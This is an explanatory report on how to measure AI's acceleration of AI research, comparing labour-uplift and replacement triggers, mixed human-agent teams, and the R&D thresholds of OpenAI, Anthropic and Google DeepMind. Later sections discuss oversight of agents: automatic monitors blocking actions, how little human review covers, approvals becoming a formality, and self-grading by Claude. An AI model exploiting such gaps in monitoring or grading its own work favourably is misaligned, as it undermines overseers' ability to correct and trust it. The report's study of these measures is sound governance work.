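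The labour uplift needed for a given pace of progress keeps rising, so a fixed uplift threshold goes out of date. A threshold of 9x might match a doubled pace when a laboratory first reaches it. A year later, a laboratory still at 9x could be progressing only a little faster than it did before AI. A government that wants the trigger to indicate a particular pace would have to keep raising the threshold, or measure the pace as well.

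### Whether labour can make up for a shortage of chips

Under the Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. This may be wrong. Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but at some point they have to test an idea at close to full scale, and their skill doesn't increase the speed of the chips running that test.

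Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa used for code and other work. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where σ is 1. The next table shows what other values would mean for a company that needs its algorithms to improve three times as fast. It assumes that labour and experiment compute start with equal weight and that the company gets no extra chips.

| σ | Largest speedup in algorithms from unlimited labour | Labour uplift needed for a 3x speedup |
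|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2x | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 5x | 26x |
| 1 | No limit | 9x |
| 2.58 | No limit | 5.8x |

The value in the last row comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies buy a lot more of an input when it gets slightly cheaper, they can probably use it in place of the other input. For each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes.

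Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and got the opposite answer. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest models, which keep growing, so they counted how many near-full-size experiments a company could afford instead of its raw computing power. Chips had become cheaper relative to wages, but near-full-size experiments had become more expensive. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

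The data are too thin to decide between the two versions, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to apply OpenAI's reported 2024 split between research and training spending to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first version has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

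For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five AI researchers at leading companies to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The researchers thought that limited computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back, even with 900 times the labour.

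How far a fixed supply of experiment compute would hold progress back depends almost entirely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is 1 and the two inputs matter equally, a 900-fold increase in labour makes algorithms improve 30 times as fast. With half of normal progress coming from algorithms, the overall pace rises about fifteenfold. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour raises the overall pace by only half. A company could then meet any replacement trigger and almost any labour uplift trigger without doubling its pace of progress, and it would have to measure that pace directly to find out.

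Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give computing power an even larger role. Their model assumes that investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an intelligence explosion based on software alone. Because this is an assumption rather than a finding, it can't settle the dispute.

Companies can also respond to a bottleneck by buying more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have sped up has a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute in proportion. In the Cobb-Douglas example, a company that triples both its labour and its experiment compute triples its rate of algorithmic progress, the same gain it would get from a 9x labour uplift alone. A trigger set at a 9x labour uplift would miss this company even though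 its pace had tripled. Tadepalli calculates that such an expansion would bring AI's contribution to Anthropic's acceleration below one half, though the calculation is based on what Anthropic had an incentive to do.

### The case for replacement

The argument for a replacement trigger starts with the point that companies can't reach the largest possible speedups while people still have to do part of the work. If people do a tenth of the work at their old speed, labour uplift can't exceed 10x, however fast the agents are. With σ at 1 and half of normal growth coming from algorithms, a 10x uplift raises the overall pace to only about 2.1 times normal. If people do a hundredth of the work, the limit is 5.5 times normal. Reaching 15 times normal requires the 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought described, which means people can do at most about a thousandth of the work.

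This supports using replacement as a sign of extreme acceleration, but the same numbers are a reason not to rely on it as a sign of milder acceleration. In the first case, the pace has already doubled while people still do a tenth of the work. One criticism in METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

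Replacement also matters because companies can copy agents. Training a human engineer takes years and produces one engineer. Once an agent can do the job, a company can run as many copies as it has chips for, around the clock. Whitfill and Wu write the total labour as

L = H + A × K/c

where H is human labour, K is the computing power available for running agents, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and c is the computing power that one agent needed at the start. If a laboratory can run 10,000 agents and then triples the efficiency of its algorithms, it can run 30,000 on the same chips, and the additional 20,000 can look for the next improvement. This feedback barely exists while every agent needs a person to direct it, because the number of people limits the number of useful agents.

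The ratio r measures whether the feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and concludes that the software has probably improved faster. That favours an explosion once AI does the research. But companies were also buying more chips during that period, so software may not keep improving at the same rate without more chips.

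Copies also run on chips that researchers could use for experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas example with equal weights, a laboratory that moves half of its experiment chips to running agents loses 29% of its algorithmic progress before counting the agents' work, and the agents must double its labour to make up the loss.

A company can test what an agent is able to do before any of its researchers use it, but can measure uplift only after they start using it. A government could require the test before the company puts the agent to work on the next model. An agent that passes may still be too expensive or too awkward to use, as at laboratory A, so the test shows only that acceleration may be possible, not that it will happen.

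### Early signs and late ones

A leading indicator changes before the thing people care about, and a lagging indicator changes after it. For the construction of new houses, applications for building permits are a leading indicator and sales of finished houses are a lagging one.

Suppose an agent passes a test of engineering work in January. By April, researchers have handed it much of their work and are getting more done. They find better methods over the summer, and the company uses them to train a new model in the autumn. Researchers then need another model or two to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good model, so confirmation could come more than a year after the test. If the pace doubled in the autumn, every six months of waiting would bring a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

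Even evaluators with exceptional access were slow to recognise that models may have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold on 15 July. METR published that judgement 16 weeks later, on 5 November. It still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low.

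People who can test only public models are further behind. 机器之心 reports that in November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, while its best public model scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

Observed acceleration is the most direct evidence of what a government wants to know, but its size depends on the measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The general capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. Part of the difficulty is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored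 137 on Anthropic's index, against o3's 149. A trigger set at "twice the pace" has to specify the measure, because a company could be far above the threshold on one measure and below it on another.

AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Hardly any of that speed-up can have come from agents doing research. When Anthropic's results jumped in 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed possible causes besides more productive researchers: the company might have been catching up with its rivals, used an unusually large amount of training compute, or found a better way to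 teach general agentic skills. A replacement or labour uplift trigger avoids some of this confusion, because a large training run doesn't make researchers faster until they use the model it produces.

Tests of autonomy come early, but forecasters are unsure what to conclude from them. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events generally) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration. That would mean effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

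The forecasters then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Assuming that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench's day-long problems made little difference to either group's forecasts. The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

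Most of these forecasters therefore expected no threefold acceleration by the deadline, even given a result that would meet a demanding replacement trigger. The deadline was tight, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin before 2027. A smaller or later acceleration would not have counted. The medians are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts date from August 2025, before most of the evidence from inside Anthropic.

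An early warning also requires a test that still works, and Kinniment and colleagues found that such tests are getting harder to provide. Chan and colleagues add that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas, and that good results may not lead to productivity when agents face the frictions of a real workplace. These problems are a good reason to watch for more than one kind of sign, as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends.

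Labour uplift appears after a capability test and before an observed acceleration, when researchers are using an agent but have not yet trained a better model with the results. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. They want companies to track it in a standard form, because outsiders would otherwise have to infer it from indirect signs. But they expect individual companies to hesitate, since the figures could help competitors and draw regulators' attention.

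## Teams of people and AI agents

Most of the figures AI companies have begun to publish about their own automation describe teams of people and AI agents. Agents can do nearly all of such a team's work without meeting a replacement trigger, because a person still steps in now and then. Uplift is also awkward to measure for these teams, since the usual calculation divides by the hours people work, which are shrinking.

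### How people and agents divide the work

In a mixed team, people set the goals, agents do the work, and people review the results. A researcher might start the morning by describing a different experiment to each of four agents. One agent soon asks which dataset to use, two finish by lunch, and the fourth spends three hours fixing the wrong bug. The researcher answers the question, reads the two results, and restarts the fourth agent with a better description.

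By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once, counting agents started by other agents. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) infers from the spread that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly. A company-wide average may therefore describe very few of its teams.

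Agents have also replaced some of the help that colleagues gave each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions.

People still make most of the decisions at the start and end of a project. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Over six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

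OpenAI counted the interventions, not how long they took. If an agent does an eight-hour task with one five-minute correction from a person, it has done about 99% of the work, but the task still fails a test that allows no human help.

### When the human share approaches zero

Suppose a project would take people 100 hours without AI. Agents do a share f of the work, and people do the rest in 100 × (1 − f) hours. Output per human hour then rises by a factor of

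1 / (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law for the case where the agents' share takes no human time. Kwa's general formula for labour uplift gives the same result when coding is instantaneous and more code can't make up for a lack of other work.

In practice people spend time checking what agents produce. If every hour's worth of agents' work takes v hours to review, the factor becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + v × f)

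The table compares the two formulas. The last column assumes that people need six minutes to review an hour's worth of work (v = 0.1).

| Share of work done by agents | Human hours left out of 100, before review | Output per human hour, no review | Output per human hour, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2x | 1.8x |
| 90% | 10 | 10x | 5.3x |
| 99% | 1 | 100x | 9.2x |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000x | 9.9x |
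| 100% | 0 | Undefined | 10x |

Without review, the uplift figure becomes useless at full replacement. A laboratory fails a strict replacement test at 99% and passes only at 100%, where calculating its uplift requires dividing by zero. The figure is also unreliable as f approaches 100%. If an auditor measures f as 50% with an error of one percentage point in either direction, the true uplift is between 1.96x and 2.04x. With the same error at 99%, the true uplift could be as low as 50x or could be undefined.

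If people review the agents' work, output per human hour stays finite. Once agents do all the work, it equals 1/v, where v is the hours of human review per hour of work, so it measures only how quickly people review. A laboratory could raise its figure from 10x to 100x by reviewing each hour of work in 36 seconds instead of six minutes.

Relaxing the replacement test to allow a capped amount of human time turns it into an uplift test with a very high threshold. For example, a cap of 15 minutes of human help per 40-hour week of agents' work (1/160 of the time) is the same as requiring f to be at least 99.4%, or output per human hour on the listed tasks to be at least 160x.

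The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Agents would then be doing 99% or 99.9% of the work. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. Such a future would never set off a trigger that requires agents to work with no human help.

Output per human hour can rise without progress getting faster. Suppose a laboratory replaces 495 of its 500 engineers with agents and its total output stays the same. Its output per human hour rises 100-fold. To detect acceleration, a trigger should use total output divided by the number of people the laboratory employed in a fixed year before AI. This laboratory would then score 1x, and the score would still be defined if the last five engineers left.

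The share f also has to be measured against the work people would otherwise have done. Setting f to Claude's share of the merged code at Anthropic, which is more than 80%, would give an uplift of at least 5x. But Redwood Research has guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code with very little value.

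Counting hours instead of lines solves only part of this problem. In the earlier example of an engineer who runs experiments and builds dashboards, the week's work would have taken 144 hours by hand and took 36 with AI. So f is 75% and the formula gives 4x, although the week's work was worth only about 2.1 times as much as before. A reader of the Redwood Research blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes the work a company takes on. This is a fair objection to using f to measure uplift, but it goes too far for a replacement trigger, which measures who does the work.

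### Four ways to test a mixed team

Experiments can measure what a mixed team achieves, and they don't require an estimate of f. Four comparisons are useful, and each holds something different constant.

| Comparison | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone and a person with AI | The whole effect of AI | Few people will work without AI |
| A person with an older model and a person with a newer one | The gain from one generation of models to the next | It has no baseline without AI |
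| A person with AI and the AI alone | What the person still adds | The answer depends on the person |
| A novice with AI and an expert with AI | What expertise still adds | A novice may get help from someone else |

The first comparison is the most direct, but by early 2026 it had become hard to run, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Experimenters could reuse old tasks that already have recorded times for people working without AI. METR's time-horizon tasks are a good source, but agents can now do many of them alone, which leaves the person in the team little to do. The old tasks also resemble engineers' current work less and less.

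The other three comparisons let everyone keep their AI tools and are cheap. At $200 an hour per engineer, 50 tasks that each take a mixed team an hour would cost about $10,000 in wages. Testing several engineers on each task would cost more, but it would help separate the effect of the model from the skill of the person. An engineer shouldn't repeat a task with a second model, because the first attempt makes the second easier.

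### One generation of models against another

METR tried the second comparison in its November 2026 pilot. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active work on the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

The participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR calculates the speedup as the ratio of these times, which is about 1.8.

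The first improvements to a script are usually the easiest, so the speed of the finished script is a poor guide to how productive people were. An engineer who cuts its running time from 60 minutes to 30 in the first hour might need the rest of the day to reach 25. METR compared how long each group took to reach the same result, so it didn't have to decide how much that last five-minute reduction was worth.

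The pilot's time measure also suits people who work with agents. It counts only active human time, so an hour in which an agent runs unattended adds nothing, and an hour spent directing three agents counts as one hour. But a model that needs less attention will look faster by this measure even if the work takes just as long from start to finish. When each experiment depends on the one before, a regulator would also want to know the total elapsed time.

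The 1.8x figure compares people's speed using Fable 5 with their speed using Opus 4.6, so it can't show whether a company has met a trigger that compares people with AI to people without it. The pilot is consistent with Opus 4.6 making people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI. Fable 5 would then make them 2.7 times as fast, which would not meet a trigger set at 3x. The pilot is also consistent with Opus 4.6 making them four times as fast, in which case the figure for Fable 5 would be 7.2 and the trigger would be met.

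One way to compensate for the missing baseline is to test each new generation against the previous one and multiply the gains. Three successive gains of 1.8x would give a total gain of about 5.8x. Errors would also multiply. If each of five comparisons overstated the gain by 20%, the total would be about 2.5 times too high.

There is reason to expect errors in that direction, because good test tasks are economically useful and easy to grade, and AI companies try hardest to improve their models at such tasks. One example is making a script run faster, since a computer can time the result. The gain on work that is harder to score, such as deciding what to study next, could be much smaller.

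Engineers also stop doing some tasks once a model can handle them. Before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, they spent a lot of time building simple parts of web pages by hand. A test based on those tasks would have shown a large gain from the new model, but the engineers soon spent most of their time on other things.

### What a person still adds

The pilot's 1.8x figure compares one mixed team with another, so it doesn't show how much the people contributed. If Fable 5 could have improved the script just as much alone, the 4.4 hours of human work were unnecessary. Comparing a mixed team with the same agent working alone measures that contribution, and it is the most useful of the four comparisons for a replacement trigger.

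Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that would each take an unaided person four hours. Alone, it completes 50. With a person who works for ten minutes on each task, it completes 90. The team has done 360 hours' worth of work in about 17 human hours, so output per human hour is about 22 times that of an unaided person. But the agent would have completed 50 of the tasks anyway, so the person added 40 tasks, or 160 hours' worth of work. That is a little under ten hours' worth for each hour the person worked.

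Now suppose a better agent completes 89 of the tasks alone and 90 with the person's help. Output per human hour is still about 22x, because the team does the same work in the same time. But the person has spent 17 hours to add one four-hour task, and would have achieved more by doing tasks by hand. Comparing the team with the agent alone shows that the person's contribution has almost disappeared, which can't be seen from the average output per human hour because it is the same for both agents.

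A replacement trigger could be met when teams of people and agents do no better than agents alone on a representative set of tasks, even if a person still approves every result. A company then couldn't stay below the threshold just by keeping a nominal sign-off.

How much a person adds to an agent's work depends on their expertise. On a large codebase, a newcomer might add nothing, while an engineer who has maintained the code for years might prevent half of the agent's mistakes. A trigger should use the company's own experts, since replacing only its weakest staff is a much lower bar. Comparing a novice and an expert who use the same AI shows how much expertise matters. If they do equally well, expertise no longer adds anything, though both people may still be useful.

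The result of an experiment also depends on how it judges code quality. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its index of research notes, summarises a March 2026 finding about code that agents wrote for a widely used programming benchmark. The software projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests. An experiment scored only by those tests would have missed whatever a reviewer adds by sending that code back.

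Two of a person's contributions are hard to measure this way. Someone has to choose the tasks before the experiment starts, so the comparison doesn't measure goal-setting. And a reviewer who almost never improves the results may still catch the one action in ten thousand that would have done serious harm. A test on 100 tasks will probably not include such an action. A company could therefore find no measurable benefit from its reviewers and still have a good reason to keep them.

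### OpenAI's ratio and its research intern

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. The ratio had been below one before June.

Kahn describes the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work, but OpenAI's ratio counts agents' running time, and nobody knows how much an hour of that time is worth. If an agent's hour is worth as much as a person's, and people get as much done themselves as before, total output per human hour is 4.1x what it was. Output is about 1.3x if an agent's hour is worth a tenth as much, because many runs fail or duplicate each other, and about 10x if it is worth three times as much.

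The ratio can also fall when agents improve. If agents learned to do the same work in half the time, they would use half as many agent-workdays, and a ratio of 3.1 would drop to about 1.6 unless researchers gave them more to do. The ratio can also rise without any change in the agents, since a company would double it by dismissing half its researchers. Counting completed tasks instead of workdays would fix the first problem, as long as the tasks stayed comparable.

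OpenAI's other measure is a milestone, an automated research intern that does well-defined tasks under human direction. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much direction people may give. OpenAI's published success rates suggest that these omissions matter. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the 46% completion rate for two-to-four-hour tasks covers work researchers had delegated. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect to go well, so the rate for all research tasks of that length is probably lower.

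The intern milestone is closer to a replacement trigger than to an uplift trigger, but by definition it requires a mixed team of people and AI. A system could meet it whether a researcher answers its questions all day or only writes one sentence of instructions at the start of the week. Because the milestone can be met only once, it can't mark a later change from the first arrangement to the second.

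OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less human input, but the reduction in human input would have to be quantified before anyone could use it as a threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the core challenge is to automate research in a way that keeps people involved in improving AI. A company that did this could accelerate research enormously without ever meeting a strict replacement trigger.

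### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic measures the first by rating its work on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise.

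Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI involvement.

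This scale separates supervision from full autonomy. If people at Anthropic only supervised, Claude would lead 100% of the work, but the share at full autonomy would still be zero. A government could set a threshold for each share to tell which change had happened.

The scale is much less useful for working out uplift, because the same published percentages are consistent with different amounts of it. Suppose the 26% is a share of the hours people would have needed without Claude, and people do 5% of the work in those tasks, which Claude leads. Suppose Claude collaborates on another 64%, and people do 90% of the work in the remaining 10%. If people do half of the collaborative work, output per human hour is about 2.4x what it would be without Claude. If they do a fifth of it, the figure is about 4.3x.

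Having Claude grade its own contribution has an obvious weakness, even when a separate copy is the judge. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a matter of opinion, and a small shift in where Claude draws it could move a large share of the work across a threshold. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor the measure. They could regrade a random sample of the tasks by talking to the people who did them.

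By Anthropic's figures, human approval already falls far short of covering everything its agents do. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic monitor checked actions before agents took them and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed about 50 of them. Having people approve every decision, at ten seconds each, would have required more than 17,000 full-time reviewers. People can approve goals and finished results, but other AI systems have to check most of what happens in between.

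### Time, headcount and permission

The levels on Anthropic's scale don't distinguish an hour of careful supervision from a quick glance. Three measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), could help. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and which actions AI systems are allowed to take without human approval.

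A permission list might allow agents to start experiments that cost less than $1,000 but require a person to approve a large training run. Chan and colleagues consider such lists one of the easiest ways for a company to start tracking oversight. Headcount is also fairly easy to track, and outsiders can estimate it from public sources. Recording researchers' time takes more work, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations develop the software for it.

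Laboratory B shows how these measures would change as human work shrinks. Its 500 engineers produce as much as 5,000 would without AI, so agents do about 90% of the work. Suppose agents then take over the remaining 10%, total output stays the same, and the engineers only approve results. Later, the laboratory drops the approvals but keeps its staff. The table assumes that an agent-workday is worth one human workday.

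| Measure | Engineers do a tenth of the work | Engineers only approve | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Work at full autonomy | None | None | All |
| Engineers' time spent on approval | Some | All | None |
| Engineers employed | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Actions that agents may take unapproved | Some | Some | All |

The ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays barely changes, even though the engineers go from doing essential work to doing none. Headcount doesn't change until the laboratory lays people off, and it could rise if each engineer who directs agents has become worth more to the company. A trigger meant to catch both changes needs time records, which show when engineers move to approving agents' work, and the permission list, which shows when that approval ends.

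Time records also show how the hours that AI saves are used. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could free researchers to do more oversight, but the company could instead assign them to making AI more capable. Agents would then produce more work to check, without any added time for checking it.

In the approval stage, the engineers at laboratory B have 48 minutes to check each day's worth of agents' work. If the agents' output rises tenfold and the staff stays the same, they have less than five. The permission list and the share of time spent on approval would be the same in both cases. A company should therefore report the time per approval and how often reviewers reject something. It could also plant known errors in the agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch hardly any, their approval is a formality, and a replacement trigger should treat the agents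 as working alone.

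## How existing and proposed triggers combine the two definitions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates AI R&D, and all three use both definitions. The thresholds are part of voluntary safety policies that the companies write, apply and amend themselves. Governments have so far used much looser wording.

### The companies' thresholds

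The table paraphrases the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. Where a threshold has two parts, meeting either one is enough.

| Threshold | What meets it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Replacement |
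| | Or AI capabilities improve at twice the normal pace, plausibly because of automation | Uplift, measured by the pace of progress |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Uplift, in the language of replacement |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Replacement |
| | Or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Uplift, measured by the pace of progress |
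| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Replacement |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Uplift, with no set factor |

Anthropic's replacement clause is about what its models could do, so a model would meet it even if nobody at the company used that model. The cost limit gives a little warning, because at the rates of price decline that Chan and colleagues cite, an agent that costs five times as much as a researcher will cost the same as the researcher about three to nine months later.

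The pace clause is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have predicted, and also twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has seen without much help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even more acceleration. In a footnote, Anthropic repeats its warning that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress.

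Anthropic used to have a lower threshold as well. In March 2025 it split its AI R&D threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder responses, might be sensible.

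OpenAI's High level depends on how much the model helps researchers compared with their own work in 2024, although its mention of an engineer makes it sound like a replacement definition. A model could meet it through many small kinds of help without being able to do an engineer's job. If researchers didn't use an agent that could do the job, the agent wouldn't meet the level.

OpenAI has already reached this level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High when it launched the model on 17 November, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not qualify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI describing Astra as the first model at this level that it has deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached it earlier. The framework's specific requirement at this level is stronger security around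 the model.

At the Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The same rule applies to cybersecurity, and OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in that category but still released them, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. A Critical rating for self-improvement might therefore lead to more safeguards and a release rather than a long halt. The rules may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity.

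Google DeepMind treats automation and acceleration as separate levels, so it can record which has happened. But an inspector would have to decide what "substantially" faster means.

### Davidson's two warning signs

Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, defines a danger level and then works back to its warning signs. The level is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress here includes better training algorithms, prompts, fine-tuning and agent tools, but not more chips. A company that used to take a year to halve the computing power needed for a given capability would now take four months, and would cut it by a factor of eight in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without more computing power for training.

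The uplift sign is a doubling of the pace of software progress. A company should pause if it makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason, unless it already has protective measures such as security that can keep out a hostile state. The long window makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger a pause. If AI is very likely the reason, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough.

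This sign can come too late if progress speeds up suddenly. Suppose a company's pace jumps from normal to three times normal. After nine months at the new pace, the last 18 months contain 27 months' worth of progress from the fast period and nine from the normal one, which add up to the required three years. By then, the company has been at the danger level for nine months. With the shorter window, the delay is three months.

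Davidson therefore adds a replacement sign. The company gives each new model a test of, for example, ten AI R&D tasks, and pauses if an agent can do five of them by itself. The test has to make it very unlikely that a model could fail and still triple the pace of software progress, but it doesn't have to predict how much the model would speed up research.

If the ten tasks take equal time and together make up all of AI R&D, an agent that does four of them instantly leaves 60% of the work to people. By Amdahl's law, research can then go at most 1.7 times as fast, well short of three times.

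However, this calculation assumes that the agent is no help with the other six tasks. An agent that did 90% of every task and needed a person to finish would score zero out of ten, but it could raise output per human hour tenfold. Laboratory B works this way, so it would not show the replacement sign, but it would show the uplift sign if software progress doubled as a result.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the number. Every model that Epoch AI tried on its own office work would have failed a test made from those tasks, while OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. Davidson suggests starting with basic tasks and designing harder ones when models are about to pass, as long as failing the harder test would still rule out a tripling.

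A company that thinks the test gave a false alarm can investigate during the pause. It would let a few employees use the model, run a randomised trial and a survey, and go ahead if the gains were small. It would then review the decision every month for six months and set a new test for triggering another pause. Davidson calls the proposal a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

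### How much uplift each threshold requires

The next table uses the earlier formulas for labour and the pace of progress to put these thresholds on one scale. It assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that the company gets no extra chips. It treats Davidson's software progress as progress in algorithms. Where the table gives a range, one end assumes that all normal progress comes from algorithms and the other assumes that half does.

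| Threshold | Speedup in algorithms | Labour uplift | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level | At most 1.4x | At most 2x | At most 1.2x to 1.4x |
| Davidson's uplift sign | 2x | 4x | 1.5x to 2x |
| Anthropic's pace clause | 2x to 3x | 4x to 9x | 2x |
| Davidson's danger level | 3x | 9x | 2x to 3x |
| OpenAI's Critical level, pace clause | 5x to 9x | 25x to 81x | 5x |

The figures for OpenAI's High level are based on counting the assistant as a second researcher. That would double the number of people, which helps less than doubling everyone's speed, so the level requires a labour uplift of at most 2x.

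Anthropic's clause and Davidson's warning sign both use a factor of two, but the clause applies it to the overall pace of progress and the warning sign applies it only to the software part. If computing power supplies half of normal progress, Anthropic's clause takes effect at Davidson's danger level. The two thresholds coincide only if algorithms supply nearly all of normal progress.

The gap between OpenAI's two levels is much larger. A company could go from 2x labour uplift to 25x or more without meeting another of OpenAI's thresholds, unless it built a superhuman research agent first. Along the way, it would pass both of Davidson's levels and Anthropic's.

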